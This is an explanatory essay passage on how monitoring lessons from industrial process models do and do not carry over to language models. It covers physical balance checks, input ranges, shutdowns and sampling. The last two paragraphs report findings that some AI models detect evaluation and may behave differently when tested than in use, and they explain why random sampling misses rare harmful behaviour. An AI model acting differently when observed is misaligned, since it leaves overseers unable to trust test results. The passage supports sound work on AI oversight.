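These lessons apply best when an AI system predicts one quantity and someone later learns its true value, as with readmissions, electricity demand or the remaining life of a bearing. There are some large differences between such systems and general-purpose language models.

A plant has few outputs to check, and physical laws make them easier to check. If a distillation column takes in 10 tonnes of propane an hour and 9 leave at the top, about 1 must leave at the bottom once the column is steady. If a soft sensor implies 3 tonnes, either it or a flow meter is wrong, and operators can tell without a laboratory test. Siang and colleagues recommend using such mass and energy balances to find faulty instruments. Computer code and formal proofs have checks of similar strength, but there is no equivalent of a conservation law for checking a legal summary or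 medical advice.

The inputs also differ. Emission rules can restrict a model to set ranges of its input readings, but written requests have no such ranges. Two requests may share almost every word and need opposite answers, so a request's distance from the training data is much harder to interpret than a temperature above its limit. As users get used to a system, they also change how they write and how much they trust its answers. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted to document such changes, which can alter the consequences of an answer even when the answer stays the same.

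Equipment limits how fast a plant can go wrong. A heater has a maximum output, a large vessel takes time to warm up, and engineers can add shutdown devices that do not use the model. During planned shutdowns, they can clean the exchangers, recalibrate the instruments and install a new model while nothing depends on it. An online service may have no such pause, and its provider decides when the model changes. Software agents can also repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

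AI models may behave differently when they are tested, and this is the difference with the least precedent in a plant. A catalyst decays at the same rate whether or not a technician is drawing a sample. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some AI models detect when somebody is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in a test than in use. If they do, a good result may describe only the model's behaviour under test, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

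Part of the remedy is to sample ordinary requests after the model has answered them, so that nothing in a request reveals that someone will check the answer. This works well for drift, which affects many answers, but badly for rare failures. If a model does something harmful in 1 of 10,000 requests, reviewers who read 200 random answers have a 2 percent chance of seeing a case. To study such behaviour, testers have to construct situations that might provoke it, and these are the situations a model is most likely to recognise as tests.
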